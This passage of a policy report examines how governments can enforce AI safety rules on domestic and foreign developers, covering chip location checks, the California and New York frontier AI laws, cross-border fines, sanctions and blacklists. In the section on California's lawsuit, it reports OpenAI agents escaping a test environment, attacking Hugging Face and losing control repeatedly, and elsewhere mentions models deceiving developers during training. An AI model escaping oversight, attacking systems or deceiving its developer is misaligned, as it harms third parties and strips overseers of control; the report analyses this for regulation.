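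Other proposals would apply the condition to whole countries, with the newest chips going only to those that join an international safety regime and accept inspections. Either way, inspectors would need to find out what a lab had used its chips for. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the weights it was training, and the lab would record how it had trained each model. Inspectors would check whether the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched the records. If a lab had secretly trained a model above an agreed size, some of its fingerprints would not match. The method would need new software on the chips. It would only show how a lab trained a model, so someone would still have to test what the model could do.

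### Checking where a chip is

A government's ability to enforce conditions on chips depends on how well it knows where they are. One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to respond to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes.

Suppose a company says that a chip is in Malaysia, just across the border from Singapore. A server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves its hardware. If the signed reply arrives within 3 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cheat can't make the signal travel faster, and delaying the reply only makes the chip seem further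 away.

The method has other weaknesses. Slow networks can make a chip look suspicious even when it is where it should be. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could use a computer in Malaysia to answer for the chip in China. A chip that is never connected to the internet can't respond, though the lack of a response could prompt an inspection.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could estimate which country a chip was in, partly by measuring communication delays. Smugglers won't install the software, so it won't catch them. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips sold abroad.

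The American chip industry's trade association opposes the bill, calling such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warning that they could damage trust in American products (SIA, 2026). Its members would bear the cost and could lose sales, but the concern about trust has some basis. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. Requiring Nvidia to track its chips could push more Chinese companies towards Huawei, which would reduce Washington's influence over them.

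Measuring delays also can't show who is using a chip. A chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass the test even if a lab in Beijing were using it over the internet to train a model. To catch that, officials have to rely on the data centre's checks of its customers, and a lab could try to evade those checks by renting through a front company with false ownership papers.

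## Legal duties, fines and prosecutions aimed at developers

To find out what a domestic lab is doing with its chips, a government can demand records, question staff under oath, and fine or prosecute people who refuse. It can do this before the lab has anything to sell. These powers are much weaker when the lab is abroad.

### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan want safety laws to cover the few companies that spend the most on frontier AI, rather than particular models or uses. One reason is that a model that learns to deceive its developer will probably do so during training, before the lab has sold it to anyone. Customers would have little chance of noticing the problem later, so rules on how they use the model would not help.

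Much of the danger also comes from how a company works. A lab with poor security could let a foreign government steal a powerful training method. A lab could also hire a saboteur, or use a model internally to trade on financial markets. Two of its models could be dangerous together if one can act on its own and a weaker one knows a lot about biological weapons. Testing each model before sale could miss all of this.

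Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI labs to banks. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a medicine rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise many financial firms as whole companies, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. A frontier lab changes its models constantly, so it looks more like a bank than a drug maker.

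A rule that applies to companies also avoids having to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. A lab could regularly report any dangerous abilities it has found in any model it is training, storing or selling.

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht reaches a similar view because product rules leave out some risks, including loss of control over models that a lab uses only internally. Leicht also warns that a lab desperate to win a race may break a product rule and accept the consequences. It might do the same with a rule about the company, unless the penalty is large.

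### Where the argument is weaker

Ball and Ramakrishnan address the objection that a developer could split its spending among several companies to keep each one below the legal threshold. They reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. These answers work well for American companies, but a regulator in Washington would find it much harder to trace the spending of a group whose accounts are in Hangzhou.

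The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. The approach's proponents accept that it would then be necessary but not enough, and say they have no very good answer for the remaining developers. Those could include many of the open-weight labs that are already hardest to reach.

The alternatives have problems too. Many laws decide which models to cover by the computing power used to train them, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this is a proxy for a model's abilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but probably fell below the usual threshold. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection that more than 200 notable models will have passed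 the threshold by 2030, although lawmakers meant it to cover a handful. Maldonado proposes that a federal agency define frontier models by their abilities and update the definition regularly.

A legal trigger based on dangerous abilities would keep the law current, but it gives labs a reason not to look for those abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this problem. It would be worse with a foreign lab, because the regulator could not make the lab look for them.

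### The California and New York laws

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, combines the product-based and developer-based approaches. A model's computing power and its developer's revenue determine who has the heaviest duties, but many of the duties concern the company's practices. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The table draws on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

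| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations in training, including later retraining | Same |
| Large developer | Also had over $500 million in revenue last year, counting affiliates | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough to believe one has happened |
| Registration | None | Statement of ownership and contacts, renewed every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
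| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Penalty for not registering | None | $1,000 a day |

Both laws require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also cover security, outside testing and the company's internal use of its own models. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a model. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule.

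The state therefore learns something about models available only inside the lab. But the companies write their own frameworks, and a vague framework is easier to follow. California's law also protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

The fines are small relative to revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a lab at the $500 million minimum, whereas the EU can fine a provider up to 3%. New York originally set its maximums at $10 million and $30 million but cut them in the March amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In the earlier example, testing would have cost the home lab $30 million, and the state had an 80% chance of collecting a fine. At $1 million per violation, the state would need to prove about 38 violations for the expected fines to match the cost of testing.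 The laws probably work more through publicity and the risk of lawsuits than through fines.

It is not yet clear whether California will use the penalty. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had promised to publish, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

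Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the states' focus on transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Federal officials have tried to override state AI laws since December 2025. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can do that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress probably could override them, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

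### Whether these laws cover a foreign lab

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, without limiting where the training takes place. AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* notes that SB 53 may therefore apply outside California. California courts normally presume that the state's laws do not cover conduct entirely outside the state, so a Chinese lab could dispute a duty to report on its internal research. Its case would be weaker for a model it offers to Californians.

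New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Deploying includes letting other people copy a model, so a lab in Beijing that publishes a model's weights for New Yorkers to download would appear to meet this requirement.

Foreign labs may fall below the thresholds anyway. Even if every chip had run at top speed throughout, the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek used for V3 would come to about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Newer Chinese models have probably used far more, but an American regulator would usually have to rely on the lab's own account.

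The revenue test treats Chinese labs differently depending on who owns them. Qwen's developer easily passes the $500 million threshold because Alibaba's revenue counts towards it. An independent lab with revenue below that would still have to report incidents and publish basic information about its models. But the main penalties in both laws apply only to large developers, so the smaller lab could ignore those duties without risking a fine.

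### What a home state can compel

California has learned most about OpenAI through older laws. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served an investigative subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in November.

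The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI knew the test environment was flawed, missed earlier signs of escape and misled the public about its monitoring. OpenAI itself told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

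The caption of the complaint cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident fits the attack poorly, because most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A nuisance claim has no computing threshold and does not require a product to be on sale. If Bonta wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it runs its experiments.

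Even a developer's home state can struggle to get answers. California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of responding to subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But he can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and a company headquartered in San Francisco can't ignore the court for long.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has similar powers nationwide. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

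The FTC has no AI safety law to enforce, so it relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under that ban, its easiest case would be against a lab that made false claims about safety. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could make such cases easier to bring, because they require labs to publish claims that investigators can check.

FTC settlements can control what a company does internally. In 2021 the agency made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an FTC privacy order it had accepted in 2012. A regulator that could enforce similar orders against an AI lab could act before a dangerous model reached the market.

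### Why fines stop at the border

In 1825 the US Supreme Court wrote that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". British courts follow a similar rule. A fine is an exercise of a state's power over the people it governs, and judges do not want to use that power on behalf of a foreign government or decide which foreign policies deserve help. Most American states, including California, have adopted a model statute on foreign money judgments that excludes taxes, fines and other penalties. A 2019 treaty on recognising foreign judgments covers only civil and commercial matters, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

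The rule depends on the purpose of the payment. The Supreme Court held in 1892 that a judgment is penal if it punishes an offence against the public, but not if it compensates a private person. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to a €2 million French award over copied photographs of Picasso's works. The money went to the rights holder, so the court held that the award was not a penalty and that California's statute did not exclude it.

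This suggests that states could reach foreign labs through lawsuits by the labs' victims. If an American lab's model broke into a French hospital's computers, a French regulator's fine would probably be unenforceable in California. But the hospital could win damages in France and ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment. The court would check whether the French court had proper jurisdiction and treated the lab fairly, and would probably refuse if the award looked like a fine. Suing for damages also only works after someone has suffered harm.

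The Commission's fines under the AI Act are easier to collect within the EU, because every member state must enforce them. If a lab had an office in Dublin and a bank account in Frankfurt, both Ireland and Germany would have to enforce a fine against it.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied tens of billions of photographs from the web, including photographs of Europeans, and lets police forces search them by face. European regulators found that this broke data protection law, and five of them fined the company.

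| Country | Fine | Date | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | March 2022 | Unpaid |
| Britain | £7.5 million | May 2022 | Tribunal annulled it in 2023, higher tribunal reversed that in 2025 |
| Greece | €20 million | July 2022 | Unpaid |
| France | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the order | October 2022, May 2023 | Unpaid |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continuing | September 2024 | Clearview did not file an objection, so it lost its right to appeal |

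The four EU countries' fines total €95.7 million, or just over €100 million with the full Dutch addition. As of April 2025, Clearview had paid none of it. Several regulators also ordered the company to delete people's data, and France fined it the extra €5.2 million for not showing that it had complied.

The British case concerned only whether the law applied. In 2023 a tribunal decided that the regulator had no jurisdiction because Clearview served only foreign police and government bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back, holding that having foreign states as customers does not exempt a private company from British law when it monitors people in Britain. The ruling is useful to regulators of foreign AI labs, but it does not compel Clearview's American bank to pay the fine.

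Clearview could not ignore American courts as it had ignored European regulators, so Americans won much more from the company. In 2022 Clearview settled a suit under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private businesses anywhere in the country. In March 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, which gives people whose faces are in the database a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million.

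European regulators have had more success with Clearview's potential customers. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 for using the service, and the Dutch regulator warned that Dutch organisations using it could expect heavy fines. These actions stopped some European police from using the product but did not remove any Europeans from its database.

### Holding directors and staff responsible

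Because Clearview would not pay, the Dutch regulator said it would look into whether the directors were personally liable. It said they might be if they knew about the violations, could have stopped them and chose not to. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, and pointed out that the managers could be arrested if they came to Europe.

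Personal liability can work abroad because people travel. In January 2017 American agents arrested Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, at Miami airport on his way home to Germany from a holiday. He received a seven-year sentence for his part in hiding illegal diesel emissions. The United States also charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens outside the EU. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American penalties because it had factories, dealers and customers in the United States.

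An arrest can also change a company's behaviour. French police detained Pavel Durov, who runs the messaging service Telegram from Dubai, when he landed near Paris in August 2024. A month later, Telegram announced it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Durov said little had changed, but Telegram reported that it had met 14 American requests for user data in the first nine months of 2024 and 900 over the whole year.

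These were ordinary crimes such as fraud, or alleged complicity in them. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes executives personally liable for a lab's safety failures. Prosecutors would need a criminal law with a clear offence, and extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries. Releasing a model without adequate testing is not yet a crime in most places. Refusing a regulator's demand for information would be a better offence to start with, because it is easy to prove. Britain's Online Safety Act already lets prosecutors charge senior managers over some failures to answer the regulator, Ofcom.

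The Tornado Cash prosecutions suggest that charges can deter other developers. The threat of prosecution could also push researchers to work in countries with no extradition treaty, or discourage them from writing down what they know about a model's dangers. A narrow offence of lying to or refusing inspectors would carry less risk of these side effects than a broad offence of releasing something harmful.

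### What makes a foreign developer reachable

A state can reach a foreign developer through its local subsidiary, its assets, its customers, its investors or its travelling staff. American labs are exposed to Europe in most of these ways. Chinese labs differ a lot in how exposed they are to the United States.

| | American lab facing Europe | Chinese lab facing the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Local subsidiary | OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish companies | Alibaba has American offices, smaller labs usually have none |
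| Assets | Bank accounts, shares in the subsidiary, money that customers owe | Little for most, apart from licence and API income |
| Customers | Many businesses and public bodies | Developers and hosting companies, often through intermediaries |
| Investors | Mostly outside Europe | Mostly Chinese, though Alibaba's shares trade in New York |
| Staff | Executives travel often, and some staff live there | Some avoid the country |

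Labs may think less about the money customers owe them than about any other asset. In many legal systems, a creditor can get an order that makes a debtor's customers pay the creditor instead. If OpenAI refused to pay a fine from the European Commission, companies that owed OpenAI for API use might have to send the money to the Commission.

A rich lab would rarely leave a large market to avoid a fine. Suppose, with invented figures, that an American lab has €10 billion in worldwide revenue and earns €1.5 billion of it in the EU. A 3% fine would cost it €300 million once, while leaving the EU would cost it five times as much in revenue every year. The lab would appeal and eventually pay. The fine works because the lab wants to stay in the EU, so in practice it depends on the value of that market, as a product ban does.

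An American fine on Moonshot would be harder to collect because the company has no obvious property in the United States to seize. But a court might be able to redirect whatever American hosts owe it under its Kimi K3 licence. DeepSeek would have even less to lose because it publishes its weights on freer terms. Alibaba is far more exposed, since it has offices, cloud customers and shareholders in the United States, and an unpaid penalty would cause difficulties for all of them.

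American investigators would also struggle to get information. China's data security law forbids companies to hand data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval, so a lab might not be allowed to answer an FTC subpoena even if it wanted to. Arrests are also less likely if Chinese researchers stay out of the United States. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the country, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained.

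A state can make foreign developers easier to reach by setting conditions for doing business there. The EU already requires many foreign providers to appoint a representative. It could also require a foreign lab to deposit money before entering the market, and the regulator could keep the deposit if the lab broke the rules. In the earlier example, a deposit of $30 million or more would make testing the cheaper choice, but only for labs that wanted the market enough to pay it.

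New York's registration rule is a modest step in this direction. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. But the penalty is $1,000 a day, or only $365,000 a year, and the act does not give the regulator power to block the model.

### Reaching conduct before release

The main advantage of acting against the developer is that the state can act before a model is released. The AI Act may not cover the Hugging Face attack if OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, but California can sue over the testing itself. The state can also read OpenAI's confidential summaries of risks from internal use and hear from employees who think the company is hiding a danger.

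California may go further. In November the state government proposed giving itself the power to set minimum standards for AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also describes a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. The legislature would have to pass these proposals into law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, also treats self-improving AI as something California still has to prepare for. Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, now works at OpenAI.

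Other governments can't get these powers just by copying the text. France, for example, could not enforce a shutdown order in California. It could more realistically make companies answer questions about their training and internal use as a condition of selling there. An American lab might agree, since it already prepares much of the same information for California.

Checking the answers would be harder. A French inspector has no right to enter a building in San Francisco, and French law would not protect an engineer in Beijing who told French regulators about a danger. Former employees who have moved abroad can speak more safely, and a government that offered them visas and legal help might learn things about a foreign lab that it could not get by subpoena.

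## Blacklists and sanctions against named foreign developers

A government that can't collect a fine from a foreign lab can still forbid its own companies to deal with that lab. The United States does this more effectively than any other country, because many foreign companies need American technology and many foreign banks need dollars. Its two main instruments are the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what a foreign company can buy, and the Treasury's blocking sanctions, which cut a company off from almost all business with Americans.

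### How the Entity List works

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests or might do so. The committee can add a company by majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

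Once the United States puts a company on its Entity List, anyone who wants to send that company an item covered by American export rules needs a licence. This includes American goods already abroad and, for some companies, foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Each entry states which items need a licence and how officials will treat applications. Most entries carry a presumption of denial.

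The Entity List does not freeze a company's money or stop Americans from buying its products. An American can still download a listed lab's model and usually pay for its API.

Until September 2025 the list covered only the companies it named, so a listed company could try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. The affiliates rule, issued that month, extended the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies, such as one in which two listed companies each hold 25%. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* (2025) explains that an exporter who learns of a listed owner must work out the size of its stake or, if it can't, apply for a licence.

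Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year in November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade truce with Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports. The US suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because the chip rules already apply to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China.

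### How blocking sanctions work

Blocking sanctions usually begin when the president declares a national emergency and issues an order describing whom the Treasury may target. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control then names people and companies.

Blocking sanctions require banks and other firms in the United States to freeze any property they hold for a named company, and bar Americans anywhere from dealing with it. The same rules apply to any company at least 50% owned by sanctioned parties. Unlike the Entity List, blocking sanctions cover payments in both directions, so an American could neither sell to a sanctioned lab nor pay for its API.

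Sanctions also affect foreigners. Most international dollar payments pass through American banks, so a bank in Paris can break American law by sending dollars for a sanctioned customer. BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion in 2014 for moving dollars on behalf of Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients.

Secondary sanctions go further and threaten foreigners whose business has no connection to the United States. In December 2023 President Biden threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled significant payments for Russia's military industry. Several Chinese banks then delayed or refused payments from Russia, although Chinese law did not require them to.

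Other governments have similar but weaker powers. The EU, for example, can freeze the assets of foreigners responsible for serious cyberattacks, and first did so in 2020. But a freeze would have little effect on a Chinese lab with no European bank account, and few banks outside Europe would drop a customer because the EU had sanctioned it.

### Why banks and suppliers do more than the law requires

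Much of the damage from a blacklist comes from companies that stop doing business they could lawfully continue. They do this because the profit from one customer is small and the penalty for a mistake is large. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty for a sanctions violation was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher, and the Treasury did not have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the rules.

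Suppose a bank earns $20,000 a year from a customer who makes payments of $10 million. The penalty could reach $20 million, so the bank loses money on average if the chance of a violation is more than 0.1%. Hiring lawyers to check each payment would cost more than the customer brings in. After the US Treasury sanctioned Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's leader, in 2020, she said that no bank would give her an account and that cash was piling up at her home.

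Suppliers also have to weigh sales against the risk of penalties. After Washington tightened its rules on the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, decided that its drives did not need a licence and kept selling them to Huawei, while its two main rivals stopped. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty, which gives other suppliers a strong reason to follow the cautious reading of an unclear rule.

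Governments can be overcautious too. In November 2026 the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China, along with six other companies. Malaysia's investment agency then advised data centres not to host, lease space to or provide services to any of the seven, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. This advice went much further than the listing, which requires a licence for sending the companies American technology. Malaysia had good reason to be careful, because BIS had just threatened to list foreigners who help Chinese companies evade the new remote-access rule.

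### ZTE and Huawei

ZTE and Huawei both make telecoms equipment in Shenzhen, and the United States accused both of breaking its sanctions on Iran.

ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. It also promised to discipline 35 employees. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about this and paid most of them their bonuses. The department then issued a denial order, which is harsher than an Entity List entry because it bans a company from receiving any item covered by American export rules. Less than four weeks later ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped.

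President Trump offered to help after an appeal from China's president, Xi Jinping. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. It also had to replace its board and accept, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department. The department lifted the ban in July, and ZTE ended the year with a loss of about 7 billion yuan, roughly $1 billion.

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. At first it allowed some sales to continue, and Huawei used the time to stockpile parts. Revenue kept growing until 2020, when the department extended the restrictions to foreign-made chips and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. Revenue then fell 29% in a year. Phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to roughly 35 million in 2021, partly because Huawei sold its cheaper Honor brand.

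| | ZTE | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Denial order, April 2018 | Entity List, May 2019, extended to foreign-made chips in 2020 |
| Early effect | Main operations stopped within four weeks | Revenue rose to 891 billion yuan in 2020 |
| Worst year | Loss of about 7 billion yuan in 2018 | Revenue of 637 billion yuan in 2021 |
| Terms for relief | $1.4 billion, a new board, American monitors | None made public |
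| Outcome | Ban lifted after three months | Revenue of 862 billion yuan in 2024, still on the list |

In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, and by 2024 its revenue was only 3% below its peak.

The outcomes differed partly because Huawei could survive longer without American parts. It had its own chip designers, several times ZTE's revenue and a year's warning before the strictest rules arrived. American officials also let suppliers sell to Huawei, approving licences worth about $61 billion between November 2020 and April 2021.

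Huawei also had no obvious concession to offer that would get it off the blacklist. The Commerce Department punished ZTE for breaking specific promises and could tell it what it had to do to end the punishment. American officials worried that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment to spy, and Huawei could not resolve that concern by paying a fine or changing its board. A company that sees no way off a blacklist has good reason to invest in replacing its American suppliers, as Huawei did.

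ZTE's settlement is the more encouraging precedent for AI safety because it put American-chosen monitors inside a large Chinese company. But ZTE accepted them when it was weeks from collapse, and Chinese companies have since had eight years to learn from its mistake.

### Zhipu and the listings that never appeared

Zhipu, a Beijing lab now called Z.ai, was the first of China's leading language-model developers to go on the Entity List. The Commerce Department added it and several related companies in January 2025, accusing them of helping to modernise China's military through AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

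The US blacklisting of Zhipu probably had little effect because the chip rules for all Chinese companies already covered what Zhipu most needed from the United States. The company has since released a series of open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, and raised more than $500 million when it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Zhipu's current problems have causes other than its blacklisting. It planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed part of the delay to American labs' better safeguards against distillation. The same person said the new limits on rented computing power could push the release into 2027. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model about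 a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the account fits the pattern that losing computing power or access to a rival's API hurts a lab more than being blacklisted does.

The committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department had not published the decision by June 2026, according to *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, a Reuters report in Malay Mail. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and of using shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. More than 100 other companies were also waiting to be listed, and the department had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in over ten years. Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, wanted to avoid provoking Beijing.

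The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which by June 2026 included Alibaba and Baidu. Both strongly reject the label, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). The list restricts the Pentagon's own purchases rather than exports, but the companies fear it will damage their reputations and lead to tougher sanctions.

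### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Fable 5. He also accused it of using servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as quoted in *White House* (Stan, 2026). Officials also discussed sanctions and adding Moonshot to the Entity List. Moonshot denied training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers.

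*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) points out that Kratsios presented no evidence that Kimi K3 was trained on Fable 5's answers. Researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible, because Moonshot must have started training such a large model well before Fable 5 went on sale. But labs can use distillation in the last stage of training, when they teach a nearly finished model to solve problems, and that stage can be short. The dates therefore make extensive copying from Fable 5 unlikely, but they don't rule out some copying.

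The claim that Moonshot copied from older Claude models is easier to believe. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had traced more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, made through fraudulent accounts, to Moonshot. This is still an accusation by a competitor, but it is specific and doesn't depend on when Fable 5 went on sale.

The Treasury would need a legal basis for sanctions over distillation. American law already allows sanctions on foreigners who steal trade secrets, and a law that President Biden signed in January 2023 requires them for significant thefts. Moonshot could argue that a model's answers aren't secret if Anthropic sells them to any customer who asks. Using false names to get the answers breaks Anthropic's terms of service, but such breaches are usually a matter for civil courts.

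The claim about chips would give officials a stronger case, because using restricted chips without a licence is a normal reason for an Entity List entry. But an entry would have little effect on Moonshot, as it did on Zhipu. Blocking sanctions, by contrast, would cost Moonshot American income, because large cloud companies could no longer pay for a Kimi K3 licence.

By early December neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek had appeared on the Entity List or the Treasury's sanctions list, as far as is publicly known. Washington has pressured their suppliers instead. *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* (Pereira, 2026) reports that the November listings of Megaspeed and six other companies concerned the diversion of AI chips. One of them, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses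 all its overseas computing power, The Business Times reports.

### How often sanctions change conduct

The best-known study of economic sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg. Its 2007 edition covers 204 episodes since the First World War and counts 34% as at least partly successful. The success rate was 51% for sanctions that sought a modest policy change and close to 30% for most larger goals.

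These results depend heavily on how the researchers defined success. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the target met the demand and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. An episode in which the target met part of the demand, and sanctions were one significant cause among several, would score 3 × 3 = 9 and count as a success.

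Robert Pape, a political scientist, reviewed an earlier edition in 1997 and accepted only 5 of the 40 cases it counted as successes, or about 4% of all 115 cases. Of the other 35, he thought military force had decided 18, the target had not given in at all in 8, and the rest were unclear or not economic sanctions. Elliott replied that Pape set the bar too high by giving sanctions no credit when governments combined them with force.

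Both counts probably miss some successes. A target that gives in to a threat is never sanctioned, so it often drops out of the data, as Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, argued in 2003. Threats may therefore work better than the sanctions imposed when they fail.

Governments often don't distinguish between changing a sanctioned target's behaviour and limiting what it can do. A study of the United Nations' targeted sanctions by Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho assessed these goals separately and found that sanctions achieved the first in about 10% of episodes and the second in about 28%. American measures against Huawei limited the company in this way, setting its chips back by years without getting it to agree to anything.

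Most of this research is about governments. A company may give in more easily than a government because it can't tax anyone to cover its losses. Ahn and Ludema estimated in 2017 that Russian firms sanctioned after 2014 lost about a third of their revenue and over half of their assets' value compared with similar firms. They later found that Russia had protected the firms it considered strategic. China would very likely do the same for a leading AI lab.

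The evidence gives some support for using sanctions to enforce a safety rule, because handing a model to testers is a modest demand. It gives much less support for using them to stop a lab from building powerful models, which is closer to the major goals that sanctions seldom achieve.

### Whether safety has been a reason for a listing

No developer appears to have gone on either list because its model was unsafe. The Commerce Department's stated reasons are mostly military work, sales to Russia or Iran, and passing American goods to others on the list. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities* describes a December 2022 round of listings that included many Chinese AI chip firms, and most of the reasons concerned China's military.

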